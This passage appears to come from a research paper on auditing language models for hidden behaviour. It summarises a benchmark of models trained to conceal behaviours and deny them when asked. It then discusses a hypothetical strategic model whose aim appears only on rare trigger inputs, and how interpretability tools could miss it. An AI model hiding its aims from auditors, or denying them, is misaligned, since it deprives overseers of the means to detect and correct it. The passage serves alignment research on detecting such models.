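Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues broadened the test in *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that the models deny when asked. Their investigating agent did best with tools that examined only outputs, especially those that used another model to write varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped. But a tool that revealed useful evidence on its own did not always improve the agent's results, so some failures came from how the agent used the evidence. Hidden behaviours were easier to find when researchers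 had instilled them with documents rather than example conversations.

The aim of each of these models was visible in at least some of its answers, so auditors had something to investigate. The strategic model's aim is visible in its answers only when $t(x)=0$, and auditors may never find such an input. If the aim arose by accident, the training data may also contain no documents that reveal it. The model's internal features might still reveal it, but an autoencoder that minimises average error can omit a feature that is rarely active.
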